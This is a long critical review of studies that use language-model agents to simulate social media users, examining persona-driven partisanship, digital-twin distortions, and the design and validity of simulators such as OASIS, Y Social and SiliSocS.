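Michailidis and colleagues describe the edited network as moving toward "almost full integration", which seems too strong if that network resembles real Twitter. A cross-party share of 21.5% corresponds to an E–I index of −0.57, where −1 means that no links cross party lines. If people in an evenly divided population ignored party when forming links, half of all links would cross.

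Deleting party affiliation from the personas improves the network, but it doesn't make each agent a better model of the person. Agents who aren't told their party will obviously sort less by party. The researchers reply that they left in ideology and important issues, from which the party can often be inferred, and this answers part of the objection. But the statements they removed were true. A real strong Democrat knows which party she supports and may still follow a few Republicans, whereas these agents did so at a realistic rate only after the researchers removed their party from the personas.

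The result undermines a claim from the earlier Amsterdam experiment, in which Larooij and Törnberg found that showing agents more posts from opponents had very little effect on segregation. The feed in the new experiment works in much the same way, and almost no agents with full personas crossed over either, but many did with the edited personas. The earlier intervention may therefore have failed more because the agents would refuse nearly any opponent than because changing a feed has limited effect.

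The excess partisanship doesn't depend on the platform's follow rules either. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study by Chang and others in which models generated a whole social network at once from personas based on the US census. Those networks also had too many links between members of the same party. Political affiliation predicted who was connected to whom better than gender, age, race or religion did.

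### "You love soccer"

If political statements dominate because they make up so much of the persona, adding other statements might weaken their effect. Michailidis and colleagues told half the agents they loved soccer and the other half they hated it. Political polarisation stayed the same in every condition.

The agents started to divide over soccer, and more so as the political statements disappeared. This fits the salience explanation, because each remaining statement would then have more influence. But the division over soccer soon levelled off and stayed far smaller than the political one, so presence in the prompt can't fully explain the polarisation. The training data probably contain far more hostility between Democrats and Republicans than between people who like soccer and people who don't.

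One sentence is a weak test of dilution, particularly as the analyst's persona already included wine, galleries and podcasts. A longer description of someone's non-political life might have more effect.

### Five hundred answers per person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave models far more information. A digital twin is an agent that imitates one particular person. Each twin was given that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and demographics, which took the person almost two and a half hours to complete. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, asked the twins the same questions, and compared their answers on 164 outcomes, including whether someone would share a given article on social media.

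They also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts, and with no personal information. In the table, an accuracy of 1 means every answer matches the person's exactly. The correlation measures how well the answers track which people score higher or lower than others.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
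| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy. They improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. The full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is also one point off each time.

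Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The first is that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic personas than to those of the people themselves. The average distances were 0.132 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 and 1.5 points on a seven-point question.

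Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education and income and for political moderates. This is a problem for simulations of political Twitter, where people with strong views write much of what others read.

The fourth distortion is in the twins' opinions. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more relaxed about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. They also reported using TikTok and Netflix less. The last distortion is that the twins are too rational and know too much. They tended to answer correctly when a question had a right answer. They were also more likely than people to choose what they watched online to influence later recommendations, and a simulated user who does that is a poor subject for testing a feed.

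Well-known experiments can hide this last problem. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic test but none in a newly designed one. They had probably learned the classic test's expected result from their training data.

### Too similar within groups, too different between them

The Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

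This is compatible with the finding that twins vary too little, because the gap between groups can grow while the overall spread shrinks. Suppose four Democrats answer a seven-point question with 3, 4, 6 and 7, and four Republicans answer with 1, 2, 4 and 5. The group averages are 5 and 3. If the Democrats' twins answer 5, 5, 6 and 6 and the Republicans' twins answer 2, 2, 3 and 3, the gap between the averages grows from two points to three, but the standard deviation of all eight answers falls from 1.87 to 1.58. The two groups of twins also don't overlap, whereas two of the real Republicans gave higher answers than one of the real Democrats.

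Republicans who agree with many Democrats on some issue are the people most likely to repost across party lines, so a simulation without them will look more divided than the survey it is based on.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics but understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Their answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On questions about lived experience, such as access to services, the models sometimes erased differences that the surveys had found.

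So researchers can't correct the problem by reducing every group difference by the same amount, because a correction that fits party politics might make the answers about health care worse.

### What personas reproduce well

Personas contain some real information. In Peng and colleagues' study, the correlation between twins and people was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, though usually small. It was higher for questions about personality, conflict and how people interact with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others.

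Simulated respondents can closely match a whole population's average answers when the topic is familiar. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that their digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. The error reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the twins failing. But we would expect this pattern if the models' training data included many published polls on the first two questions and few or none on the others.

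A study in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 could also predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well, according to QUT, an Australian university. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to know whether a change to a platform would have an effect, but simulating a network is a different task. An experiment usually measures the average response to one message, while in a simulation one user's error changes what other users see next.

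Michailidis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with ANES personas answered survey questions. There too, the agents' average answers resembled people's, but within subgroups the agents were more partisan than the real respondents.

### Which repairs have researchers tested?

Newer or larger models haven't helped much so far. Peng and colleagues repeated their study with GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, up to Gemini 3 Pro. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the original survey answers. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, at temperature 0. Centaur, which other researchers had trained specifically to predict human behaviour, did worse. Morris and colleagues report that newer models and combinations of models didn't help either.

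Giving models more information about each person has had mixed results. The 500 answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy, and a summary a tenth as long worked about as well. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gave GPT-5 data on voter turnout and an extra question about attitudes, and let it reason step by step. Accuracy didn't reliably improve and sometimes fell, and the immigration estimate was off by 11.3 points.

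The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Michailidis and colleagues suggest building personas from interviews, because people in an interview talk mostly about what is important to them, which a survey leaves out and an interview could supply. *AI-generated survey data*, an online guide for researchers, also recommends interviews where accuracy is critical. Peng and colleagues are more cautious about the best-known study of this kind, because its data aren't public and other researchers can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the questions the agents later had to answer.

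Changing the wording has a clear effect, but researchers don't yet know which wording is right. Cheng and colleagues recommend specific topics, which reduced caricature in their tests. Deleting the love and hate statements corrected only the thermometer gap. Michailidis and colleagues warn against searching for the persona that best matches a benchmark. They advise researchers to publish the full text with its cut-offs and to use each deletion as a control to measure how much the conclusion depends on the wording.

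Their experiment did not test a version that follows from their own explanation. If the problem is that every answer is always active, the software could store the answers separately and add one to the prompt only when it is relevant to the feed, much as HiSim does with memories. The analyst's view of the NRA would then appear beside a story about gun laws but not beside one about baseball. This would only partly solve the problem, because her view would still be in the prompt whenever she had to judge someone like the hunter.

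Another approach is to correct for the bias after the model has made its predictions. A National Academies presentation describes how to do this with 10,000 model predictions and real answers from 100 people. Suppose the 10,000 predictions put support for a policy at 62%. For the 100 people, the model predicts 60%, but only 51% actually support it. Subtracting this nine-point overestimate from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 53%.

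How much this saves depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If the correlation between predictions and real answers is *r*, then *n* people plus an unlimited supply of predictions are worth, at best, as much as

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

people without the model. With the twins' average correlation of about 0.2, 100 people become the equivalent of 104. With a correlation of 0.8, they would become 278.

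The method also works only on a finished estimate. In a simulated network, an agent that wrongly refuses to follow an opponent changes its own feed and what it passes on to others, and correcting the final average can't undo those changes.

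## OASIS: testing changes to a news feed on 13,835 agents

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, showed real tweets to 13,835 agents and tested which changes to the feed made the agents engage more with news. Nothing an agent did appeared in another agent's feed, so errors couldn't spread from agent to agent.

The experiment runs on OASIS, a simulator that Yang and colleagues designed for nearly the opposite purpose. They wanted to simulate up to a million users who follow, answer and influence each other.

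### The parts of OASIS

Most earlier simulators were built for a single study. OASIS has five parts that researchers can replace separately, so the same software can imitate X (formerly Twitter) or Reddit. The environment server is a database with tables for users, posts, comments, follows and every action taken. The recommender selects posts for each agent. The agent module stores the agent's memory and calls the language model to make each decision, and the time engine determines which agents take a turn. The fifth part spreads the calls to the model over many processors.

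On the simulated X, some posts come from accounts the agent follows, ranked by likes. The recommender picks the rest from everyone else's posts, using a score with three factors:

$$\text{score} = \ln\!\left(\frac{271.8 - \text{age}}{100}\right) \times \max\bigl(1,\ \log_{1000}(\text{followers}+1)\bigr) \times \text{similarity}$$

The first factor is 1 for a new post and shrinks as the post ages. The second is 1 for an author with fewer than a thousand followers and 2 for an author with a million, so if two posts are equally new and relevant, the more popular author's post scores twice as high. The third is the similarity between the post's vector and one representing the agent's profile and recent posts. The simulated Reddit uses Reddit's published formula, in which a post can rank level with one 12.5 hours newer if it has ten times as many net upvotes.

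The version that Yang and colleagues now distribute has 23 actions on its menu, up from 21. Besides posting, liking and following, an agent can search, look up trending topics, mute someone or take back a like. Researchers choose a subset for each experiment. The prompt describes `do_nothing` as the usual choice, for when "you just don't feel like reposting or liking a post".

### Who takes a turn

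The time engine selects agents using their 24 hourly probabilities, which Yang and colleagues calculate from each user's past posts:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\max_k f_{kj}}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is how often user *i* posted in hour *j*, and the denominator is the highest value for any user in that hour. A time step lasts three minutes, so the software makes 20 random draws per hour for each user.

Suppose Dana posts in only three hours of the day. The table also includes one of the hours in which she is silent.

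| Hour starting | Dana's posts | Busiest user's posts | Probability per step | Expected turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 08:00 | 3 | 20 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 13:00 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 20:00 | 8 | 40 | 0.20 | 4 |

The simulated Dana takes about 17 turns a day, mostly at 03:00, although the real Dana posts mostly in the evening. This happens because the formula compares her only with other users in the same hour. The busiest user in any hour gets a probability of 1, even if that user posted only once. Dividing by the same number in every hour would preserve the daily rhythm. If that number were 40, Dana would average half a turn at 03:00, one and a half at 08:00 and four at 20:00.

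The flaw matters less in the paper's own comparison with real data, because each run covers only 150 minutes and uses three or four of the 24 values. To test the time engine, Yang and colleagues set every probability to 1 and repeated the simulation for 28 of their source posts. The results matched the real data much less closely because the agents acted far too often. This shows that the amount of activity matters, but to find out whether its timing matters, they would have needed to compare the real schedules with a constant, realistic rate.

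Low probabilities also make very large simulations practical. In the run with a million agents, ordinary users had a 1% chance of a turn in each of 60 steps. They would average 0.6 turns each, and about 55% of them (0.99⁶⁰) would never get one.

### Comparison with 198 real cascades

A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from one post. Yang and colleagues took 198 cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users, from two collections of Twitter rumours. They rebuilt the accounts as agents running on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and let them like, repost, follow or do nothing. Then they released the original post and compared the simulated cascade with the real one.

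OASIS measured the scale, depth and maximum breadth of each cascade of reposts. If Ana posts something, 50 people repost it from her, and five more repost it from one of those 50, the scale is 56 users, the depth is two steps, and the maximum breadth is 50 users. The error is the typical gap between the simulated and real curves, divided by the real curve's final value. It averaged about 30%, so for a cascade that reached 200 users, the simulation would typically be off by about 60.

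The simulated cascades had the right scale and breadth on average, but they were too shallow. A post by a popular account reached its followers and then mostly stopped. The researchers attribute this to their simple recommender and thin user profiles, which capture a celebrity's influence better than that of the ordinary users who pass a post along.

It is hard to say whether a 30% error is good, because OASIS was compared only with versions of itself, such as one without a recommender, and in the *S³* study two simple spreading formulas had done about as well as the agents. The test was also easier in one respect than predicting a real cascade. The researchers found their users through the repost trees, so each agent stands for someone who eventually reposted the message. The many people who saw it but didn't repost it are missing, as they were from HiSim's data.

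Another OASIS experiment, which is closer to testing a change to a platform, shows that a simulation can be right about one change and wrong about a closely related one. It repeats an earlier study with real people, in which researchers gave some comments on a website a first like or a first dislike and watched how later readers voted. Agents and people behaved similarly after a first like. After a first dislike, people tended to vote the comment back up, whereas agents added more dislikes.

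### A short persona and forty real tweets

Li and colleagues switched off much of what makes OASIS a social network. Their agents can't write posts, and a random draw replaces the recommender. The time engine has no role, since every agent takes a turn in each of the 20 time steps. The agents have no contact with each other, so they are more like 13,835 people answering a questionnaire than members of a community. Adding agents makes the averages more precise but can't produce group behaviour.

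Each persona contains a name, username, age, gender and level of education. One agent is Liam O'Connor, a 19-year-old man with a bachelor's degree and the handle @LiamPoliSci. GPT-4o-mini invented the names to suit the other details. The personas don't include a political party, which leaves less room for the partisan stereotypes described earlier. But they also don't include interests, apart from a randomly assigned university subject for some agents. The mix of education levels is odd, with 15% of agents having a doctorate and 10% having no formal education.

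At each step, an agent sees 40 tweets from a pool of 467,312. About 32,000 of these come from 35 news organisations with high reliability ratings, such as Reuters and the Associated Press. On average, four of the 40 tweets are political, close to the share on the real Twitter. The researchers removed tweets with links or images. They also replaced the original dates, which span several years, with random times between 1 and 3 May 2023. The feed is sorted from newest to oldest, so a tweet's position does not depend on its content.

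Memory is simpler than in HiSim. The prompt includes the feeds and actions from the last five steps in full, and the software drops anything older. By the sixth step, the prompt contains up to 200 old tweets as well as the 40 new ones. A single call to GPT-4o-mini returns all the agent's decisions, which can include any number of likes, comments, reposts and follows.

### Five feeds

The researchers randomly assigned each agent to one of five feeds and kept it there for all 20 steps. Added news posts replaced randomly chosen tweets, so the feed always had 40 posts. The celebrity feed showed the same two news posts that other agents saw, but the software changed the author to a celebrity such as Taylor Swift or LeBron James.

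| Feed | News share of feed | News share of actions | News actions per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.027 |
| Two news posts added | 6.2% | 7.6% | 0.227 |
| Two added, under celebrity names | 6.2% | 15.0% | 0.347 |
| Four added | 11.2% | 12.0% | 0.363 |
| Two added and moved to the top | 6.2% | 40.8% | 1.618 |

The last two columns are predictions from a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. It estimates how much each change multiplies the number of news actions, after adjusting for age, gender and education. For two added posts, the estimated coefficient is 2.136, so the predicted rate rises from the control group's 0.027 news actions per step to 0.027 × e²·¹³⁶, or about 0.23. Over 20 steps, a typical control agent would engage with news about once every two runs, and an agent with news at the top would do so 32 times per run.

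All four changes increased engagement, and the differences between them are statistically significant, but with this many agents almost any difference would be. For example, the gap of 0.016 between celebrity names and four added posts is significant, but Li and colleagues rightly call it negligible.

For the two feeds that only add posts, the share of actions involving news tweets stays close to the share of news in the feed. Agents that chose tweets at random would produce nearly the same figures, so these two results show little sign that the agents' choices depend on whether a tweet is news.

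The celebrity names doubled the news share of actions without adding any news. Most of the increase came from reposts and follows. Some of it may come from the prompt, where agents read that they "may see posts from famous celebrities marked with (Verified)", a label the software then adds to the celebrity names. People browsing Twitter get no such notice. The follows are also a doubtful measure of interest in news, because an agent that follows Taylor Swift after seeing her name on a Reuters story may be interested in her rather than the story.

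### Dividing the effect by the dose

Li and colleagues checked their results against a field experiment with YouTube users, reported in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024). Participants kept a browser extension installed for four weeks. In the second and third weeks, the extension played news videos for one group in a hidden tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube would treat them as news viewers and recommend more news. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change. The analysis covers 1,188 people.

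During the treatment, news made up about 16% of the recommendations to the group with the hidden videos, compared with 8% for the control group. The share of news among the videos that group watched rose by 16.29 percentage points relative to the control group. The banner had no detectable effect.

An extra video watched on YouTube isn't comparable with an extra like on Twitter, and the YouTube group received a larger increase in news. Li and colleagues therefore divided each effect by its dose:

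$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{increase in news share of actions or viewing}}{\text{increase in news share of what the user was shown}}$$

| | Two posts added | Four posts added | YouTube users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (percentage points) | 6.55 | 10.98 | 16.29 |
| Dose (percentage points) | 4.93 | 9.86 | 11.99 |
| Efficiency | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.36 |

They call the figures closely aligned. I find the agreement much less impressive than it looks, mainly because users who picked at random would already have an efficiency of exactly 1, with every extra point of news in the feed adding one point to their news share. The relevant range is therefore only 1 to 1.36, and the agents with four added posts are closer to random choice than to the people. Those agents are also the fairer comparison, since their dose of 9.86 is nearer to the YouTube dose.

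Similar ratios can also come from different behaviour. In the YouTube control group, news made up 7.7% of recommendations but only 3.6% of viewing, so people tended to skip it. The agents in the control group chose news roughly in proportion to how much of it they saw.

The human figure depends on how one measures the dose. Yu and colleagues report average recommendation shares that differ by 8.73 points between the groups. Li and colleagues instead used the raw data to calculate the dose for each person over the whole treatment period, reasonably, since the effect had been calculated that way too, and got 11.99. With the published figure, the efficiency of the YouTube users would be 1.87, well above either simulated value. The choice of method can also change the result greatly. When Yu and colleagues estimated the narrower effect of one day's recommendations on the next day's viewing, an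 extra point of news recommended added only 0.16 points of news watched.

YouTube also recommends more news to people who watch the news videos it recommends, so the amount of news they are shown depends partly on how they responded to earlier recommendations. In the simulation, each feed is a new random draw, regardless of what the agent did before.

A matched replication would give people and agents the same feeds on the same platform and count the same actions. It could also include a change that failed with people, such as the banner. Agents that ignored the banner would be better evidence than agents that clicked on more news when they saw more of it. Li and colleagues describe their comparison as initial evidence rather than a matched replication, and suggest making predictions with agents and then testing them on people.

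### The top of the feed

The YouTube comparison covers only the added posts. Moving news to the top had the largest effect, more than four times that of either celebrity names or four added posts, but there is no comparable human study of that change.

The control group shows that the effect comes from a tweet's position in the feed. Tweets appeared in random order, so those at the top were no more interesting than the rest. Even so, agents engaged with 85% of the tweets in first place but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower, and the first three tweets got 70% of all actions. Whether a tweet was news didn't matter much. In first place, ordinary tweets got 0.99 actions on average and news posts got 0.94.

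A randomly placed news post has a 3 in 40 chance of landing in the first three places. The feed with news at the top always puts one news post first and the other third. The agents strongly prefer posts at the top of the list, so two posts on another topic would probably have done nearly as well in those places.

People also prefer posts near the top, but the size of their preference is very different from the agents'. In *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025), 585 people looked at screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts and chose one to three out of ten that they would like to read. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different places. The odds of choosing a post were about 40% lower when it was in the bottom half than when it was in first place. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced them.

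| | Posts in the feed | Share of choices if position didn't matter | Actual share for the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 10 | 30% | 35% |
| Agents, control feed | 40 | 7.5% | 70% |

Differences between the two settings would tend to flatten the curve for people. The people had only ten posts and two minutes to look at them, and had to choose at least one. On a real feed, many people stop scrolling long before the fortieth post, which also concentrates attention at the top.

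But an agent receives all 40 tweets as one long input and doesn't scroll or get bored. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models use information differently depending on where it appears in a long text. Memory might strengthen the tendency, because if an agent liked the first tweet in each of the last five feeds, its prompt contains five examples of doing so.

In the simulation, moving news to the top gave the two added posts a roughly eightfold boost. In the Reddit experiment, posts in first and third place got 20% more choices than the average post. By a rough calculation, a 20% boost in the simulation would raise news actions from 0.227 to about 0.27 per step. Moving news to the top, which had the largest effect of the changes tested, would then rank below both celebrity names and four added posts. It would need a boost of about 70% to match four added posts.

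The true figure for a long feed is probably between 20% and eightfold, so it is reasonable to expect moving news up to help. But the experiment can't establish that it would help more than the alternatives. Li and colleagues warn against taking the size of the effect at face value, but still conclude that moving posts up is substantially more effective.

They also suggest separating a tweet's rank from its place in the prompt. For instance, the software could label each tweet with its rank and then list the tweets in random order. If the agents still favoured the tweet labelled 1, they would be responding to the ranking. A preference for whichever tweet came first in the text would instead be a quirk of how the model reads the prompt.

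The order of the five feeds was the same for agents of every age, gender and education. This is only weak reassurance, because all the agents run on GPT-4o-mini and so tend to respond to posts in similar ways, and their personas contain little beyond those three traits. In the Reddit experiment, Chan and colleagues found no clear effect of age, gender or education on what people chose. An interest in the topic raised the odds of choosing a post by 40%, and being a regular reader of the community it came from raised them by 110%.

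### The agents that never acted

The prompt tells agents to read the posts, "engage with those you find relevant or interesting" and behave naturally, then reminds them of the four actions they can take. The original OASIS prompt describes doing nothing as normal, but here it isn't one of the listed actions, so an agent can keep quiet only by not calling any function. The agents in the analysis took at least one action in 98.8% of their turns, whereas a person may well open an app, read for a while and close it without doing anything else.

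Li and colleagues began with 15,000 agents and dropped the 1,165 that did nothing in any of the 20 steps. If agents normally stay silent in about 1% of turns, none should be silent 20 times in a row, so these can't simply be the quietest members of a varied population. Some runs may have failed for technical reasons, in which case it was right to drop those agents. Or an agent that did nothing at the start may have seen its inaction in memory and kept repeating it.

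The losses were also uneven. If each group started with about 3,000 agents, the control group lost 553 of them, or 18%, and the other groups lost between 122 and 173, or 4% to 6%. Random assignment is very unlikely to produce such a gap. The added news may have prompted some otherwise silent agents to act. If so, dropping the silent agents hides an effect of the changes to the feed.

Putting them back wouldn't change the order of the results. Counting each one as zero lowers the control figure from 0.027 to about 0.022 and the highest from 1.618 to about 1.55. Yu and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the people who signed up, because they had watched too few videos or had removed the extension early. But they checked that these exclusions didn't differ significantly between the groups, and repeated the analysis with looser rules.

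The two studies also exclude different kinds of people. The field experiment measures viewing, so it includes someone who watches news on YouTube but never likes or comments on anything. In the simulation, an agent that reads every news post but never reacts to one counts as having no interest in news. If it never reacts to other posts either, it is left out of the data.

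## How the action menu and the number of permitted actions change behaviour

The agents in the OASIS news-feed experiment had no do-nothing option and acted on almost every turn. Other simulators let agents stay silent, limit the number of actions, or push agents to take more. These settings can change how active the simulated users look even when the personas and the feed stay the same.

### Choosing an action before seeing a post

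*Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that splits each turn into two steps. The software first shows the model a list of eight words: NEWS, POST, COMMENT, REPLY, SHARE, READ, SEARCH and NONE. After the model picks one, the software sends a separate prompt for that action.

- For reading, the software picks one of the recommended posts at random and asks for YES, NO or NEUTRAL. It records YES as a like and NO as a dislike, and may then ask whether the agent wants to follow or unfollow the author.
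- For posting, the prompt asks for a short tweet on one of the agent's interests.
- For commenting, the prompt shows a post with the few messages before it and says that the comment must contribute to the conversation. It also allows the agent to be "controversial and provocative".
- For news, the prompt gives the title and summary of a real article and asks for the agent's thoughts.

This design records an agent that reads a post and has no reaction as READ followed by NEUTRAL, and an agent that ignores the platform as NONE. HiSim's `do_nothing()` does not distinguish the two cases.

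The drawback is that the agent chooses an action before it sees any posts. It can't decide to comment because a post made it angry, and once it has chosen COMMENT, it can't change its mind after reading the thread. So the number of comments in Y Social is very weak evidence of whether one feed provokes more discussion than another.

The actions agents choose may not reflect their personas much either. Rossetti and colleagues contrast their simulator, Y Social, with older ones that draw each action from fixed probabilities, and say that Y Social leaves the choice to the agent. But the prompt for that choice begins "Select a word randomly from the following list". The persona comes just before this instruction and could still have some influence, though a model that follows the instruction would ignore the persona.

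In a test run, a population of agents using a Llama 3 model grew from 1,000 to 2,000 over 100 simulated days. About 80% of them wrote more than 30 posts, but the corresponding number of comments was only 15. Rossetti and colleagues consider this typical of real platforms. But if the choice were really random, agents would pick POST and COMMENT equally often, so the gap may only show that the model prefers one word to the other.

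### A technology forum with a random menu

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) adapted Y Social to imitate the technology forum on Voat, a defunct Reddit-like site whose users leaned far to the right. They gave every agent right-of-centre politics and supplied 1,000 links shared on the real forum. The agents ran on Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model, because standard models are usually too polite to imitate Voat's users.

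Each run begins with 50 agents and lasts 30 simulated days. At the end of each day, the software removes the agents that have been inactive longest and adds new ones, so about 610 users take part in each run.

On each turn, the software draws two actions from a list of five using fixed weights, and the agent chooses one of them or NONE. The last column below shows how often each action should appear if the software draws in proportion to the weights.

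| Action | Weight | Chance of being on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 40 | 90% |
| Search | 10 | 48% |
| Comment | 6 | 30% |
| Share a link | 6 | 30% |
| Write a post | 0.5 | 2.5% |

An agent that badly wants to write a post of its own therefore has to wait about 39 turns, on average, for the chance.

The agent keeps choosing until it has used up its action budget for that round, which is between 1 and 10. The software draws the budget from a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of a budget of *k* is proportional to

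$$\frac{1}{k^{2.5}}$$

About 76% of agents are allowed one action, and only one in 420 is allowed ten. The average limit is 1.5. Before taking these actions, an agent also replies to any recent message that mentions it, and these replies don't count toward the limit.

The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and compared it with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum.

| | Simulation | Voat |
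|---|---|---|
| Users over 30 days | 610 | 591 |
| Active users per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of threads started by the top 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Pairs of users who interacted more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

The confidence intervals overlap for users, daily activity and threads, but not for comments or toxicity. Overlap is a lenient test because the real forum was much busier in some months than in others. Tomašević and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations. The simulated months also vary too little, with a standard deviation of 32 threads across the runs, compared with 146 on Voat.

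Almost all the simulated topics (99.6%) had a real counterpart. This is unsurprising, because the agents were discussing links from the real forum and had interests chosen to suit it.

The simulated forum's opening posts were almost four times as toxic as those on Voat, while its comments were slightly less toxic. Voat users mostly opened threads with fairly neutral links and became unpleasant in the replies.

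### Rates that the modeller has set

Tomašević and colleagues set the population growth, the weights and the budgets using data from ten other months of the same forum. If the simulation produces roughly the right number of users and threads, that shows the settings work, but it isn't evidence that agents would post as often as people do without them.

The chance that an agent comments on a given turn is the product of two probabilities:

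$$P(\text{comments}) = P(\text{comment is on the menu}) \times P(\text{agent chooses it} \mid \text{it is on the menu})$$

The modeller sets the probability that an action is on the menu, so only the probability that an agent chooses it when offered reflects the agent's behaviour. Suppose agents accept half of their chances to comment. With a weight of 6, commenting is on the menu 30% of the time and agents comment on 15% of turns. If the modeller doubles the weight to 12, commenting is on the menu 47% of the time and agents comment on 23% of turns, although they still accept only half of their chances. By adjusting the weight, a modeller could match the commenting rate of almost any forum, almost regardless of how willing the agents are to comment.

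To test sensitivity, the researchers reran the simulation for ten days at a time, changing one setting in each version. The results show how strongly the settings control activity.

| Change | Posts per day | Comments per day | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets spread more evenly (exponent 1.5 instead of 2.5) | +80% | +95% | +12% |
| More comments relative to posts (target ratio 50:1) | +58% | +128% | +19% |
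| Neutral personas | −2% | −3% | −47% |

Neutral personas nearly halved toxicity but left the amount of activity almost unchanged. The budget and the menu affected the amount of activity much more than toxicity, and the increases in toxicity in the first two rows are within the margin of error. In this simulator, then, the persona affects what an agent writes, but the modeller largely decides how much by setting the budget and the menu.

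Results that the researchers did not set directly are more informative, and several of them do not match Voat. Few pairs of agents talked to each other repeatedly, probably because the agents have no memory of earlier conversations. The busiest agents also wrote a far smaller share of the threads than the most prolific people on Voat did. The researchers had deliberately given a few agents large budgets, but with a ceiling of ten actions and a menu that rarely offers posting, no agent could dominate the forum.

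A simple improvement would be to report how often agents took each action when it was available. If agents commented 80% of the times they could but shared a link only 10% of the times they could, that would be a result about the agents and wouldn't depend directly on the weights.

### When agents reach the limit

Most simulators fix the number of actions per turn. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* introduces a simulator called SiliSocS and uses it to test the effect of changing this limit. The agents are voters in an invented town, Storhampton, where a mild conservative and a mild progressive are running for mayor.

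Every active agent sees ten posts and can take several actions. The researchers compared three feeds. One shows the latest posts from accounts the agent follows. The other two show posts similar to the agent's profile and recent activity. The general recommender measures similarity with an ordinary text model, and the Twitter recommender uses TwHIN, a model trained on Twitter data. The researchers expected the recommended posts to prompt more activity.

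The researchers first limited agents to 12 actions per turn and found no meaningful difference between the feeds. But the averages were all above 11, so the agents were using nearly all the actions they were allowed. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, activity rose in every feed and a difference between them appeared. The table gives the average number of actions per turn over ten runs. All rows after the first use the limit of 20.

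| | Followed accounts | General recommender | Twitter recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | |
| Limit of 12 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Limit of 20 | 15.6 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Mild request for realism | 16.1 | 17.4 | 16.8 |
| Moderate request | 12.6 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Strict request | 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Strict request, with reasoning | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | | | |
| Limit of 20 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 20.5 |
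| Strict request | 13.0 | 14.9 | 16.2 |
| Strict request, with reasoning | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

With the higher limit, the smaller model took 8% more actions on the Twitter recommender's feed than on the feed of followed accounts, a statistically significant difference. Researchers who tested only up to the limit of 12 actions would have concluded that the choice of feed did not affect how many actions the model took.

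The larger model had the same problem with a limit of 20 actions. Its averages are slightly above the limit, so the software may count some actions differently from how it restricts them. After a strict request for realism brought the model below the limit, the Twitter recommender's advantage was 25%.

Taking more than 16 actions in response to ten posts is also unrealistic, because a person would have to like or answer every post and write several new ones each time they opened the app.

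### Asking agents to be realistic

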